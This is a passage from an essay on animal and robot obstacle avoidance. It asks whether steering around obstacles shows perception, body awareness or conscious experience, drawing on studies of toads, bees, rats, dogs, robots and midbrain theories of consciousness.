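By Burge's criterion, the toads provide the best evidence, because their choices followed the real width of the gap when its angle changed. The cats provide the next best, because their hind legs cleared the block's old position from different starting points, with no signal from the block. The bats that turned at an empty place had stored something, but it may have been a route rather than a surface.

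Most of the avoidance described earlier is evidence only of sensitivity. A cockroach that turns away from the side where an antenna first touches something needs no constancy, and neither does a Braitenberg vehicle. The bees in the tunnel followed the signal rather than the wall's distance when the two conflicted. Even bats that flew between wires without hitting them may only have been comparing the loudness of echoes in their two ears. These animals may perceive surfaces in other situations, but counting collisions cannot show whether they do. The toad and cat experiments are stronger evidence because of what the experimenters changed, not because the animals hit fewer things.

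### Can an animal perceive a surface without experiencing it?

Even if a toad perceives the fence, Burge would not conclude that the toad experiences it, because he thinks perception is often but not always conscious. According to Stanbury, Burge holds that people with blindsight perceive the motion, location and size of things with constancy, and that some of them probably have no experience of what they perceive.

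Stanbury also discusses DF, a woman who lost the ability to see shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. When Goodale and Milner asked her the angle of a slot, she did no better than chance, but when they asked her to post a letter through it, she angled the letter correctly. She could also walk along a rocky forest trail without tripping, although she saw only blurred colours. DF was not blind, so she may have had some experience of each rock, but apparently not of its shape, even though she adjusted her steps to it.

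Ian Phillips takes the opposing view that all perception is conscious, so an animal that perceives a surface also experiences it. On his view, states that guide movement without experience belong to a mechanism inside the animal and are not perceptions. Stanbury defends part of this position. One of his examples is a 2006 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which a flickering pattern shown to one eye hid a nude picture shown to the other. Viewers insisted they had seen only the pattern, but the hidden picture attracted or repelled their attention according to their sexual preferences. Stanbury accepts that the viewers were unconscious of the picture but doubts that they perceived it, because the response may belong to their visual systems and not to them. He still thinks philosophers may eventually find a way to accommodate unconscious perception.

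If Phillips is right, showing that a toad perceives a fence also shows that the toad has an experience. But the toad itself must perceive the fence, and constancy in its visual system is not enough to show that. Burge's sign that a perception belongs to the individual is that it guides the individual's actions. What guides a toad around a fence passes this test, but so does the information that guides people with blindsight. Anyone who accepts both Burge's test and Phillips's view must therefore say that these people experience what guides them, whatever they report. Those who follow Stanbury in denying that people with blindsight perceive anything need a stricter test, which the toad's detour might not pass.

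The toads and cats would have trouble meeting a stricter criterion. Collett describes the toads as applying their rules automatically, even when the rules lead them into a cage. McVea notes that the cats were attending to their food throughout the delay and did not seem to need attention to remember the block. Both animals had detailed information about a surface, but the way they used it resembles what Stanbury attributes to a mechanism inside the animal.

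## Does avoiding an obstacle require awareness of one's own body?

Suppose a robot has a camera on its head and an arm that sometimes swings into view. If the robot turns away from whatever looms in front of the camera, it will keep dodging its own arm. To cross a room, it has to treat the arm differently from a chair. Animals have the same problem with their legs, wings and whiskers. This seems to support the part of step 3 about the body, since a creature that avoids obstacles apparently has to know which of the things it senses are part of itself.

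### Telling the body from the world

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes made a similar point in 1994, arguing that any animal able to move around without collisions must separate signals about its own body from signals about the world. She wanted to show how little self-knowledge this takes, as part of a dispute over the mark test. In this test, invented by Gordon Gallup, an experimenter dabs dye on the face of an anaesthetised animal and later checks whether the animal touches the dye more often when it has a mirror. Gallup took success as evidence that an animal understands itself as a psychological being. Heyes (1996), in *Self-recognition in primates*, replies that the only thing an animal needs to know about itself to inspect its body in a mirror is that its body is "distinct from the rest of the world". Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, denies that using a mirror in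 this way would indicate a self-concept. If she is right, a chimpanzee needs no more self-knowledge to find dye on its forehead with a mirror than to avoid obstacles.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser called this basic kind of self-knowledge the "ecological self", one of five kinds he distinguished. In *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception*, Starić, Arnauer and colleagues (2026) describe it as the ability to distinguish oneself from external objects, and think animals need it to avoid obstacles. They divide it into smaller abilities: registering that one's body can get in the way of things, registering its size, shape and weight, and registering how these compare with the properties of other objects, such as a branch that may not bear one's weight.

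In *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*, Boyle distinguishes two kinds of thought about oneself. Subjective thoughts, such as "I'm hungry", send the thinker to look for food without raising any question about who is hungry. When the thinker looks in a mirror and thinks "that's me", the thought is objective: it identifies the thinker with something in view, and it can be mistaken. Boyle attributes subjective thoughts to most animals but thinks objective ones are much rarer. Monkeys can use a mirror to find hidden food and to guide a hand they cannot see directly, yet they don't recognise their own reflections. So they can presumably tell their bodies from the world without ever thinking "that's me". Avoiding a wall would need only subjective thought, because an animal that registers a wall close by on the left does not have to identify itself with anything.

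Avoidance may not require even this. A Braitenberg vehicle, with two sensors wired to two wheels, receives no signals from its own body, so it has none to separate from the world's. A robot with sonar might pick up its own outgoing click, but its builder can have it ignore anything that arrives within the first 2 milliseconds. It then can't detect echoes from objects closer than 340 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 0.34 metres, which is acceptable if nothing gets that close. The robot now separates its own signal from the world's, as Heyes's argument requires, using only a timer.

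### Four ways of allowing for a body

An animal or robot can take its body into account in ways that range from having a well-placed sensor to feeling its body. We can separate these into four grades, each of which requires different evidence.

| Grade | What the creature has | Evidence that it goes beyond the grade above |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sensors | Sensors whose place on the body determines which way it turns | – |
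| Size allowance | A built-in threshold for gaps that suits its own size | Large and small individuals respond differently to the same gap |
| Body model | Stored information about its body that it can update | It adjusts when its body changes, even in situations it has not practised |
| Bodily experience | Something it is like to have that body | No agreed test |

Most of the avoidance described so far, such as a cockroach's turn away from a touch on one antenna, needs only fixed sensors. A creature's body width matters when it has to decide whether it will fit through an opening, so most experiments on this subject use gaps.

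### Bees that turn sideways

A bumblebee's wingspan is about twice the length of its body, so it can pass through a narrower gap if it flies sideways. A bee with a wingspan of 26 mm and a body 13 mm long would hit both edges of a 20 mm gap if it flew straight through, but would have 7 mm to spare if it turned side-on. *Information Is Where You Find It* describes how the aerospace engineer Sridhar Ravi had large and small bumblebees fly through gaps. As the gaps got narrower, the bees began to go through sideways, much as people turn their shoulders in a narrow doorway. Ravi and his colleagues reported in 2020 that whether a bee turned depended on the width of the gap relative to its own wingspan.

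The bees also inspected the gaps first. According to *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects*, bumblebees slow down when a gap looks too narrow or there is too little room behind it. They then fly from side to side in front of it, which lets them judge the distance to its edges from image motion.

This is good evidence of a size allowance. It is tempting to go further and say that each bee has a stored figure for its wingspan and compares it with the gap, but a comparison with the body can be built into what a creature sees. *Information Is Where You Find It* gives an example from people walking on level ground. The horizon is always at the height of the walker's eyes. For small angles, this means that:

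width of gap ÷ eye height ≈ angle across the gap ÷ angle from the horizon down to its base

Suppose a walker's eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground and a gap 0.8 metres wide is 8 metres away. The gap takes up about 0.1 radians and its base is about 0.2 radians below the horizon, so the ratio of the two angles is 0.5. From 4 metres away both angles double and the ratio stays the same. William Warren and Suzanne Whang found in 1987 that people start turning their shoulders when a gap is narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. A walker with this eye height and shoulders 0.45 metres wide could do this by turning whenever the ratio falls below about 0.37, without separate information about the width of the gap or of their shoulders.

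Bees fly at different heights, so they cannot use the horizon in this way and must get information scaled to their bodies from something else. They may also learn to avoid collisions, which *Navigating in clutter* points out can damage a bumblebee's wings. *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues* describes bees that learned safe routes past transparent obstacles, which were too hard to see to trigger any visual avoidance. If a large bee has brushed its wings against the edges of more gaps than a small bee has, it could learn to turn sideways earlier without learning anything as general as its own size.

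### Rats and dogs choosing an opening

In *Wistar Male Rats (Rattus norvegicus domestica) Are Aware of Their Dimensions*, Khvatov, Ganza and colleagues (2024) gave six rats a choice of three holes in a partition, with food on the other side. In each test trial, one hole was a circle or square 50 mm across, which the rats could get through. The other two were slots 150 mm long and only 20 mm wide. Each slot had a larger area than the passable hole, so a rat that chose the largest opening would fail. The rats headed first for the passable hole and went through it in 97 of 144 trials, compared with the 48 expected by chance. Every rat performed above chance, with 15 to 17 correct out of 24.

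Khvatov and colleagues define body self-awareness as the ability to take the physical features of one's own body into account and anticipate what will happen when it meets an object. They conclude that rats have this ability, and that it may be the earliest form of self-awareness. Their definition is functional, so even if they are right, the rats might not experience their own size.

The rats may not have needed information about their size either. Between the test trials, Khvatov and colleagues ran other trials in which the passable holes were the large ones, to stop the rats from learning always to choose the smallest. But in both kinds of trial, every passable hole was at least 50 mm across at its narrowest and every impassable one was 20 mm, so a rat could choose correctly every time by avoiding anything very thin. The researchers also used only males weighing 400–420 g, to avoid having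 to adjust the holes for each animal, so they couldn't test whether a bigger rat would turn down a hole that a smaller one accepted.

The rats could also have learned which holes they could get through, since they had two of the other trials before each test trial. Khvatov and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the rats tried to enter impassable holes less often as the experiment went on. They found no significant change, but the rats made only seven such attempts, so the test could easily have missed a change. The 47 trials in which a rat first approached the wrong hole would have allowed a more sensitive test. In 40 of these, the rat moved on to another hole without trying to enter the first, perhaps because its whiskers had touched the edges.

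Starić and colleagues tested 49 pet dogs, 25 of which had trained for agility competitions, where dogs run through tunnels and jump over bars. Each dog had to choose between two openings in a fence to reach a bowl of food. The researchers scaled the openings to each dog's measurements, so that horizontal openings, for example, were as high as the dog's shoulders, two-thirds as high, or one-third as high, which was too low to get through. The researchers used two openings rather than one because a dog that hesitates at a single small opening may just not be very keen to cross. They also criticise designs with three openings, since animals often favour or avoid the middle one.

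When one of two horizontal openings was too small, the dogs tried the passable one first an estimated 75% of the time if it was large and 97% if it was medium-sized. For vertical openings, the estimates were 87% and 81%. However, the passable opening was always the bigger one in these pairs, so a dog could succeed by choosing the bigger opening without knowing its own size. When both openings were passable, the dogs tried the bigger one first no more often than expected by chance, which suggests that they were not simply choosing the bigger opening. But they eventually walked through the bigger one more often, and the difference in size may have been too small for them to notice at first.

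Agility training did not make the dogs better at choosing an opening of the right size, although trained dogs usually reached the food faster. Trained dogs also preferred horizontal openings to vertical ones even though they had to duck, probably because agility courses have many obstacles to duck under. Several dogs chose a horizontal opening they could fit through but hit their backs on its top edge, so choosing the right gap and moving through it cleanly are partly different skills.

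### The dog on the mat

Researchers can also test what an animal knows about its body by making the body itself the obstacle. The idea goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget's observations of small children. An experimenter asks a toddler sitting on a blanket to hand it over. Children younger than about 18 to 24 months tug at it without getting off, and eventually give up.

Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, adapted this test for dogs. Each dog sat on a 70 by 95 cm mat while its owner, standing just in front, asked it to pick up a toy and hand it over. In the main test, the toy was fastened to the mat, so the dog could not lift it properly without stepping off. In the control, the toy was fastened to the ground, so stepping off would not help. Of the 32 dogs that completed the experiment, 27 left the mat on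 the first trial of the main test, compared with 14 in the control. Dogs were also more likely to leave with the toy still in their mouths in the main test, whereas in the control they tended to let go first, as if they had given up.

A dog might leave the mat just because it moved underfoot. To check this, an experimenter had earlier pulled the mat with a rope, lifting the dogs' front paws slightly, and only 5 of 49 dogs left. Lenkei and colleagues excluded those five from the rest of the experiment. They infer that the other dogs could distinguish between moving the mat themselves and someone else moving it. But the owners had told the dogs to sit during this check and gave no further command. Many of the dogs were well trained, and some came from obedience competitions, so they may have stayed out of obedience. In the main test, the command to fetch the toy gave them a reason to get up.

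The control also has a problem. Its toy was fastened to the ground and moved only about 5 cm, so a dog could not walk off with it. In the main test, a dog could keep walking towards its owner with the toy in its mouth and end up off the mat without understanding anything about its body. Lenkei and colleagues address this by looking at the dogs' hind feet, which could step off equally easily in both conditions. Across all trials, the hind feet left the mat sooner in the main test. The first trials alone showed no significant difference, so the dogs may have learned during the experiment that stepping off worked.

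Lenkei and colleagues define body awareness as the ability to hold information about one's body in mind, as an explicit object, in relation to other objects. A dog that passes the test might have this ability, or it might have learned at home that a blanket comes free when it gets off. Elephants have passed a similar test, but without the control, because the researchers could not find an object too heavy for an elephant to move.

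Many children of 18 months walk round chairs and tables but may still try to pull the blanket while sitting on it. Khvatov and colleagues describe another experiment in which children had to choose between an opening they could fit through and one they could not. They did not stop making mistakes until 26 months, though some may have misunderstood the task or been too excited to think about it. If these tests do measure awareness of the body as an object, children can get round obstacles before they have much of that awareness.

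### When the body changes

The best evidence for a body model comes from changing the body. A person who puts on a bulky backpack needs more room to pass through a gap, but the ratio of gap width to eye height stays the same, so a rule based on that ratio has to be recalibrated. A creature that could only allow for a fixed body size would keep getting stuck.

Hermit crabs are good subjects because they regularly change the borrowed shells they live in. In 2012 Kohei Sonoda and colleagues widened the shells of land hermit crabs by attaching plates, and reported that the crabs changed how they moved past walls to allow for the extra width. This is better evidence of an updatable body model than the experiments with rats and dogs, because the crabs' bodies stayed the same and only the space they took up changed. The crabs could still have learned simply by turning more sharply after each bump.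 To rule that out, an experimenter could let them get used to the plate in one setting and then test them on a different obstacle. If they allowed for the plate on the first attempt, they must have learned something about their width.

A stored estimate can also be wrong. Starić and colleagues mention crayfish that grew up in small shelters and, apparently as a result, overestimated their own size and their chances in a fight. However, the small shelters may simply have made them more aggressive.

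### Robots that learn their own shape

Researchers can inspect a robot's model of its own body directly, which they cannot do with a hermit crab. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012), calls a system minimally self-aware if it monitors some internal property and reacts appropriately when that property changes. A robot that recharges when its battery runs low would qualify. Winfield attributes a higher level of self-awareness to a robot that has a constantly updated model of itself and can run that model in a simulation to find out what an action would do before trying it.

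In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out how its own parts fitted together. It moved its motors, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models of itself that could explain the result. It then chose a next movement for which the models predicted different tilts. For example, if one model predicted that bending a leg would tilt the body by 5 degrees, another predicted 20, and the robot measured 18, the second model was probably closer to the truth. After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to work out in simulation how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the tilts stopped matching the predictions, so the robot revised its model and found a different way to walk.

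Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues built a more detailed self-model for a robot arm in 2022. The arm moved through random positions while cameras around it recorded the space it filled. From these recordings a neural network (a program that learns from examples) learned a function of this form:

inside or outside the arm = *f*(point in space, angles of the joints)

Given a point and a set of joint angles, the network calculates whether any part of the arm would be at that point. A planner can use this to avoid obstacles by checking each position along a movement and rejecting the movement if any point on the obstacle would be inside the arm. The model was accurate to about 1% of the space the arm could reach. The robot could also use it to detect damage, because a damaged arm no longer filled the space the model predicted, and could then update the model. In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and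 Lipson reported robots that learned to simulate themselves from short, ordinary videos of their own movements and could detect and compensate for damage.

These robots clearly have body models that they can update, whether or not they have any experience, but their obstacle avoidance does not show this. An undamaged arm would reach round a box in the same way if an engineer had typed in its measurements by hand. The difference would appear only if the arm were bent and the robot had to update its model. Similarly, watching an uninjured animal avoid obstacles in familiar surroundings reveals little about what it knows of its body.

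The robot arm also learned its shape through cameras that engineers had pointed at it. It didn't have to work out that the pictures showed itself, because the program treated whatever the cameras recorded as the arm. So a machine can have a detailed and accurate model of its body without the "that's me" thought that Boyle considers necessary for recognising oneself in a mirror.

### Experiencing one's body

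People usually feel where their limbs are and feel that the limbs are theirs, which is more than having information about them. In *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* (Smith and Schillaci, 2021), the roboticist Guido Schillaci calls this the "minimal self", the experience of one's own body and of controlling its movements, before any reflection on it. He thinks it depends on the brain monitoring the body and predicting what will happen to it. If so, a body model might be part of what produces the experience. Some theorists go further and hold that telling one's own movements apart from changes in the world is enough for a simple kind of experience, but that is a theory about what experience is, and the behaviour alone does not establish it.

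It is hard to find a behavior that would distinguish a creature with bodily experience from one with only a body model. Fitting through gaps, getting off a mat and adjusting to damage all depend on having the right information about the body at the right time, and robots can learn and use this information through ordinary calculation.

Even in people, behaviour can be a poor guide to bodily experience. In the rubber hand illusion, a volunteer looks at a rubber hand while their own hand is hidden. If an experimenter strokes both hands at the same time, many volunteers begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. They also tend to judge their real hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is. For some years researchers used this error as a behavioural measure of the illusion. But in 2011 Marieke Rohde, Massimiliano Di Luca and Marc Ernst found that the error could also occur when the strokes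 were out of time, or when there was no stroking, although volunteers reported feeling that the hand was theirs only when the strokes matched. The volunteers' sense of where their hand was had shifted without the feeling that usually accompanies the shift. The researchers could tell this only because the volunteers answered a questionnaire, which a dog or a bee cannot do.

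## Could steering a moving body be enough for experience?

When a bee turns right, it sees the whole room swing left, although nothing in the room has moved. Every animal that steers by sight has to distinguish this kind of motion from the movement of objects, because its view changes whenever it moves. Some scientists and philosophers think that the way animals do this gives them a basic kind of experience. This is probably the best case for connecting steering with consciousness, and it depends on what happens in the brain rather than on how well the animal avoids obstacles.

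### Telling one's own movement from the world's

Reafference is sensory change that an animal causes by moving. In 1950, the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described the problem this creates. The animal has to work out how much of the change in its senses comes from its own movement and how much from the world, although it detects both through the same sense organs.

Suppose a fly turns right at 90 degrees per second and the image slides left across its eyes at 90 degrees per second. The turn accounts for all of this, so the surroundings are still. If the image slides at 120 degrees per second, the other 30 must have another cause, such as a gust of wind that has pushed the fly round faster. In general:

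change from other causes = total change − change expected from own movement

To do this subtraction, the fly needs an estimate of its own movement. One source is an efference copy, a duplicate of the command the brain sends to the muscles. The brain can use it to predict how a turn will shift the image, and then cancel that shift. *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) cites evidence from fruit flies that insects do this. Balance organs can supply another estimate by measuring the movement.

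Without such a correction, the bee in the tunnel could crash. When it flies at 1 metre per second down the middle of a passage 50 cm wide, the images of both walls move at 4 radians per second. If it also turns right at 1 radian per second, the image speed rises to 5 on the left and falls to 3 on the right, much as if the bee were too close to the left wall. A bee that steered away from the faster side would turn further right, which would increase the difference and send it into the right-hand wall. Many flying insects reduce the problem by turning in quick bursts and holding their heads steady in between.

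Eyes that form images are useless without correction for self-motion, according to Klein and Barron, but a simple worm following a chemical trail may need little correction.

### Merker's argument

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker thinks this problem explains why consciousness evolved. His argument in *The liabilities of mobility* (2005) starts from what people are and are not aware of. When you turn your head, the image in your eyes swings round but the room seems to stay where it is. You experience a stable world in which you can act, but not the calculations that steady it or the thousands of muscle movements that carry out your plans. Merker infers that consciousness arose to help mobile animals with centralised brains make decisions, and that it must be very old.

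This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the brain produces experience by correcting for movement. People may experience the world only after their brains have made that correction, even if something else produces the experience.

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), Merker proposed that the midbrain and the structures around it are crucial to consciousness. Klein and Barron explain how these structures contribute in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016). The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin, along with information about balance and eye position. It can therefore correct for the animal's movement once for all the senses, which is more accurate and takes less computation than correcting each sense separately.

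Other structures, including the hypothalamus, monitor what the body needs. The basal ganglia and regions connected to them combine this information with what the animal has learned and where things are. Possible actions compete, and the winning action controls the body. Animals need this competition because a thirsty, hungry animal cannot walk left to the water and right to the food at the same time.

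On Merker's account, the animal ends up with a single model of itself in its surroundings, weighted by its current needs. The same gap in a fence would matter to a hungry toad as a way to reach worms and to a frightened toad as a way to escape. Merker thinks this kind of unified perspective makes subjective experience possible.

The evidence that the midbrain matters comes mainly from people. Damage to the cortex can greatly change what a person experiences, but Klein and Barron argue that no part of the cortex is reliably necessary for being conscious. Midbrain damage can impair consciousness itself. Many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and renewed activity there predicts when people will emerge from anaesthesia or a coma. Klein and Barron therefore attribute the capacity for experience to structures below the cortex, although the human cortex contributes a great deal to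 what is experienced.

### From the midbrain to the bee

Andrew Barron, a biologist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, extended Merker's theory to insects in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). The philosopher Christopher Hill, one of their critics, sets out the argument in *Insects* (2016):

1. Certain kinds of midbrain activity are sufficient for subjective experience in humans and other vertebrates.
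2. Insect brains work in the same way as vertebrate midbrains in every respect that matters for consciousness.
3. So insects probably have subjective experiences.

Insect brains look nothing like vertebrate midbrains, so the second premise depends on what their parts do. Klein and Barron match the parts roughly as follows.

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body among other things | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
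| Learning from experience | Several connected regions of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Signalling needs | Hypothalamus and nearby structures | Specialised clusters of neurons |
| Selecting an action | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

The central complex helps an insect hold a course and can keep a record of the insect's heading while its landmark is temporarily out of sight. The mushroom bodies influence whether the insect turns towards or away from something. The insect's needs affect what it learns and does. For example, flies can learn about food only when they are hungry.

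If both premises are true, we can conclude that a bee has experience without counting its collisions. Birch (2022), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, treats this as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory of consciousness. That backing makes the argument stronger than one based on a loose resemblance between bees and people, but it also means that anyone who rejects Merker's theory has little reason to accept the conclusion.

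Klein and Barron have since dropped Merker's occasional suggestion that the brain must contain a simple map with the animal on it. Their 2025 theory instead requires a "phenomenal interface", a process that converts information about the world, the body and past rewards into a common form so that the animal can compare its options. They think this lets the animal represent the world "from here" without having to think about itself.

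### Which animals are left out

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Studying the whole of consciousness*, attribute a phenomenal interface to all vertebrates and argue that many arthropods have one too, so insects, spiders and crustaceans are probably conscious of something. They consider octopuses and squid likely candidates but want to know more about their nervous systems. They exclude nematodes, earthworms, jellyfish, slime moulds and plants.

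The tiny nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, nearly a third of its cells. It has several senses and responds more strongly to food when hungry, so it combines information about the world with information about its needs. But its information about the world is limited to whatever is affecting its body wall at that moment. Klein and Barron think its drives oppose each other and the strongest determines what it does, which does not require an interface.

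A foraging bee faces a harder choice. In an invented example, a bold plan is certain to find food but gives the bee only a 30% chance of getting home, while a cautious plan gives a 60% chance of each. Adding the chances favours the bold plan, by 1.3 to 1.2. But the colony benefits only if the bee brings the food back. If the two chances are independent, the bold plan succeeds 1 × 0.3 = 30% of the time and the cautious plan 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A bee that simply added its drives for food and safety would therefore choose the wrong plan. Klein and Barron argue that an animal needs some common way of representing its options to handle problems like this.

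For the same reason, an isolated avoidance reflex would not qualify. A cockroach can turn away from whichever antenna touches a wall first, without comparing the wall with anything else. Klein and Barron would still expect the cockroach to be conscious because it has a central complex, but not because it makes that turn. They say they are more persuaded by how an organism does something than by what it does.

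The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* can learn to avoid obstacles, but it doesn't meet Klein and Barron's criterion for experience. It lives among mangrove roots and has eyes with lenses but no central brain. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put these jellyfish in a tank with grey and white stripes on the wall, where the grey stripes looked like distant roots. The jellyfish bumped into the wall at first, but within minutes they kept farther away and hit it about half as often.

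The jellyfish also makes the line itself harder to defend. If eyes that form images are useless without correction for self-motion, a jellyfish that steers by such eyes must either make some correction or see so little detail that it hardly needs one. If it makes the correction, then doing so doesn't require the kind of brain that Klein and Barron associate with consciousness. If it hardly needs to, then steering by sight is not good evidence that an animal corrects for self-motion.

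### Huxley's frog

The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley described a similar case in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata* (1874), a frog that had lost the part of its brain in front of the optic lobes. It sat still and would starve rather than feed itself, though it swallowed food put in its mouth. When someone slowly tilted the hand it was sitting on, it climbed carefully to keep its balance. It seemed blind, but when an experimenter placed a book between it and the light and irritated the skin of its hindquarters, it jumped forward and passed to one side of the book.

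Huxley thought the frog was an unconscious automaton. In his view, objects could act through its eyes and brain on its muscles without causing any sensation of light. He believed that intact animals were probably conscious, but that their consciousness had no more influence on their behaviour than a steam whistle has on a locomotive.

Merker's theory allows for the possibility that the frog experienced the book, but does not clearly imply that it did. The frog still had its optic lobes, the counterpart of the superior colliculus, which Merker considers central to an animal's model of space. However, depending on where the cut ran, the operation may also have removed the hypothalamus and basal ganglia, and a frog that starves beside its food does not seem to be using information about its needs in the normal way.

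The jump cannot settle the matter, because both interpretations predict it. We can express this as:

odds of experience after seeing the jump = odds before × (probability of the jump if the frog has experience ÷ probability if it has none)

On either account, the same surviving nerves connect the frog's eyes to its legs. If they produce a successful jump 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change. A hundred more jumps would give a better estimate of the success rate, but the ratio would still be 1. To change the odds, we would need a reason to think that the surviving part of the brain can or cannot support experience.

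### Is the midbrain enough?

Many critics reject the first premise. In *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience or the origin of consciousness*, Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016) question whether the vertebrate midbrain is enough for experience and whether it combines the senses into a representation that drives behaviour. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) defends the more common view that people need a cerebral cortex to experience anything. Even Mallatt and Feinberg (2016), who mostly support Klein and Barron, consider some of Merker's ideas controversial in *Insect consciousness*.

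Hill objects that most of the evidence supports a weaker claim. If damage to the midbrain can abolish consciousness, the midbrain is necessary for consciousness but may not be sufficient. Cutting a television's power cable stops the picture, even though the cable alone cannot produce one. To establish sufficiency, Merker needs a case of someone who is conscious with almost no cortex.

Merker's main candidates are children born with most of their cortex missing. He reports that they smile and laugh, prefer some toys and tunes to others, and turn towards objects and follow them with their eyes. Hill replies that people with blindsight can turn towards objects they deny seeing and follow them with their eyes. He thinks the children's emotional expressions may be unconscious signals that prompt their parents to care for them. This is possible, but he offers no direct evidence that the children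 feel nothing. It is hard to imagine what they could do to convince him, since they cannot describe their experiences.

Blindsight is a problem for the view that midbrain activity is sufficient for experience. Patients say they see nothing, even though their superior colliculi, in the midbrain, still receive signals from their eyes. De Gelder's experiment with grey and purple squares suggested that those signals can affect behaviour.

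Klein and Barron's distinction between the capacity for experience and its contents provides part of an answer. The patients are conscious, but losing the visual cortex may have removed vision from what they experience. Klein and Barron also warn that damage to the cortex can disrupt the regions below it. They cite James Sprague, who found in 1966 that cats with damage to the visual cortex in one half of the brain ignored objects on the opposite side, but responded to them again when he removed the superior colliculus in the other half. The cortical damage had apparently upset a balance between the two sides of the midbrain. So blindness after such damage does not necessarily mean that the cortex was the source of visual experience.

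But this answer works best when the midbrain has stopped guiding behaviour. When an object on a patient's blind side does guide a movement, Klein and Barron have to say either that the patient experiences the object or that the information has bypassed the phenomenal interface. Ian Phillips would welcome the first reply. The second implies that even an animal with the interface can avoid an obstacle without using it.

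### Walking without a central model

Holk Cruse and Malte Schilling wrote *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (2016), a commentary on Klein and Barron. Their work on Walknet, a controller based on how stick insects walk, helps explain why someone might doubt that skilful movement requires a unified model.

In Walknet, each of the six legs has its own controller, which alternates between pushing against the ground and swinging the leg forward. Signals between neighbouring legs influence when each one switches. The program doesn't specify an overall pattern, yet at some speeds three legs swing while the other three support the body, and other patterns appear at other speeds. If a swinging leg hits something, a local reflex pulls it back and lifts it higher. These rules and the sensors in the legs let Walknet handle varied and unpredictable ground. An observer might well think it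 was using a model of its whole body and the terrain.

Klein and Barron can accept this, because they infer experience from the way insect brains work and from the difficulty of problems like foraging, not from walking. Cruse and Schilling also extended Walknet into reaCog, which has an internal model of its body and uses it to simulate a movement before performing it. So a harder task may call for a more central model. But someone who doubts that Walknet has experience could have the same doubt about reaCog.

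Klein and Barron answered other criticisms in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse* (2016). They argued that requiring access consciousness is too restrictive, and that an insect brain can perform the key functions of a midbrain despite having fewer neurons. They also acknowledged that the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with experience remains unsolved. A critic could therefore accept their whole account of how bees navigate and still ask why that navigation counts as consciousness.

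### Are bees naturally blindsighted?

A philosophical zombie processes information and behaves like a conscious creature, but has no experience. Allen-Hermanson (2008), in *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, suspects that bees are natural zombies. He is arguing against Michael Tye's first-order theory. Tye argues that bees are conscious because they learn, pursue goals and adjust their behaviour flexibly, but thinks that caterpillars, which respond automatically, are not.

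Allen-Hermanson replies that bees pose a dilemma for Tye's theory, on which a perception is conscious only if it is available to form beliefs. If bees have no beliefs, the theory implies they have no conscious perceptions. If bees do have beliefs, their thinking is so similar to what happens in blindsight that people with blindsight probably also have beliefs about things on their blind side. But Allen-Hermanson considers blindsight perception unconscious, so a perception that leads to beliefs of this kind is not enough for experience.

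Some evidence suggests that blindsight involves more than reflexes. Patients improve with practice. In one kind of experiment, researchers showed the word "river" or "money" on the blind side, and this affected how patients understood the word "bank" when they heard it, even though they insisted they had seen nothing.

A bee sets off to find flowers by itself, whereas a person with blindsight usually has to be asked to guess. Allen-Hermanson thinks people need prompting because they do not know what kind of response to make. Monkeys with blindsight need no verbal encouragement, and evolution could have built the right responses into simpler animals. This is a plausible explanation of why bees might act spontaneously without experience.

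The argument from blindsight works better against Tye's claim that flexible learning is enough for experience than as an argument that bees feel nothing. A person with blindsight has lost part of a system that normally produces conscious vision, whereas a bee's visual system is intact. Perception that guides flexible behaviour might therefore be conscious in a bee even if it can be unconscious in a damaged human brain. The argument also assumes that blindsight is unconscious, which Phillips disputes. It is a weaker objection to Klein and Barron, because they rely on how the bee's whole brain is organised.

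### Bennett's first-order self

*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) reaches a conclusion close to Merker's, but starts from what an organism must represent to learn about causes.

In their example, Bob has seen Alice wear a raincoat only when it rains. He wants rain, so he forces her to put the coat on, and is disappointed. His mistake was to treat a coat that Alice chose to wear as equivalent to one he made her wear. To avoid it, he has to represent his own part in what happened:

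observation = {Alice is wearing the coat}

intervention = {Alice is wearing the coat, Bob made her wear it}

Subtracting the first set from the second leaves the fact that Bob was the cause. Bennett and colleagues call whatever picks out the cause of an intervention a "causal identity". A fly could use one to distinguish "the image slid left" from "the image slid left because I turned right". An organism has what they call a first-order self if a single causal identity covers everything it does. They regard this self as equivalent to reafference. An organism will develop a first-order self only if its body can represent the difference between its own actions and other events, and if doing so helps it survive.

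"First-order" here contrasts with two higher levels of self. A second-order self is a creature's prediction of how another creature sees it, as when a stalking cat hides from its prey, and a third-order self adds awareness of being self-aware. On this scheme, experience begins at about the level of a housefly, while nematodes and box jellyfish can learn but have no self and no experience.

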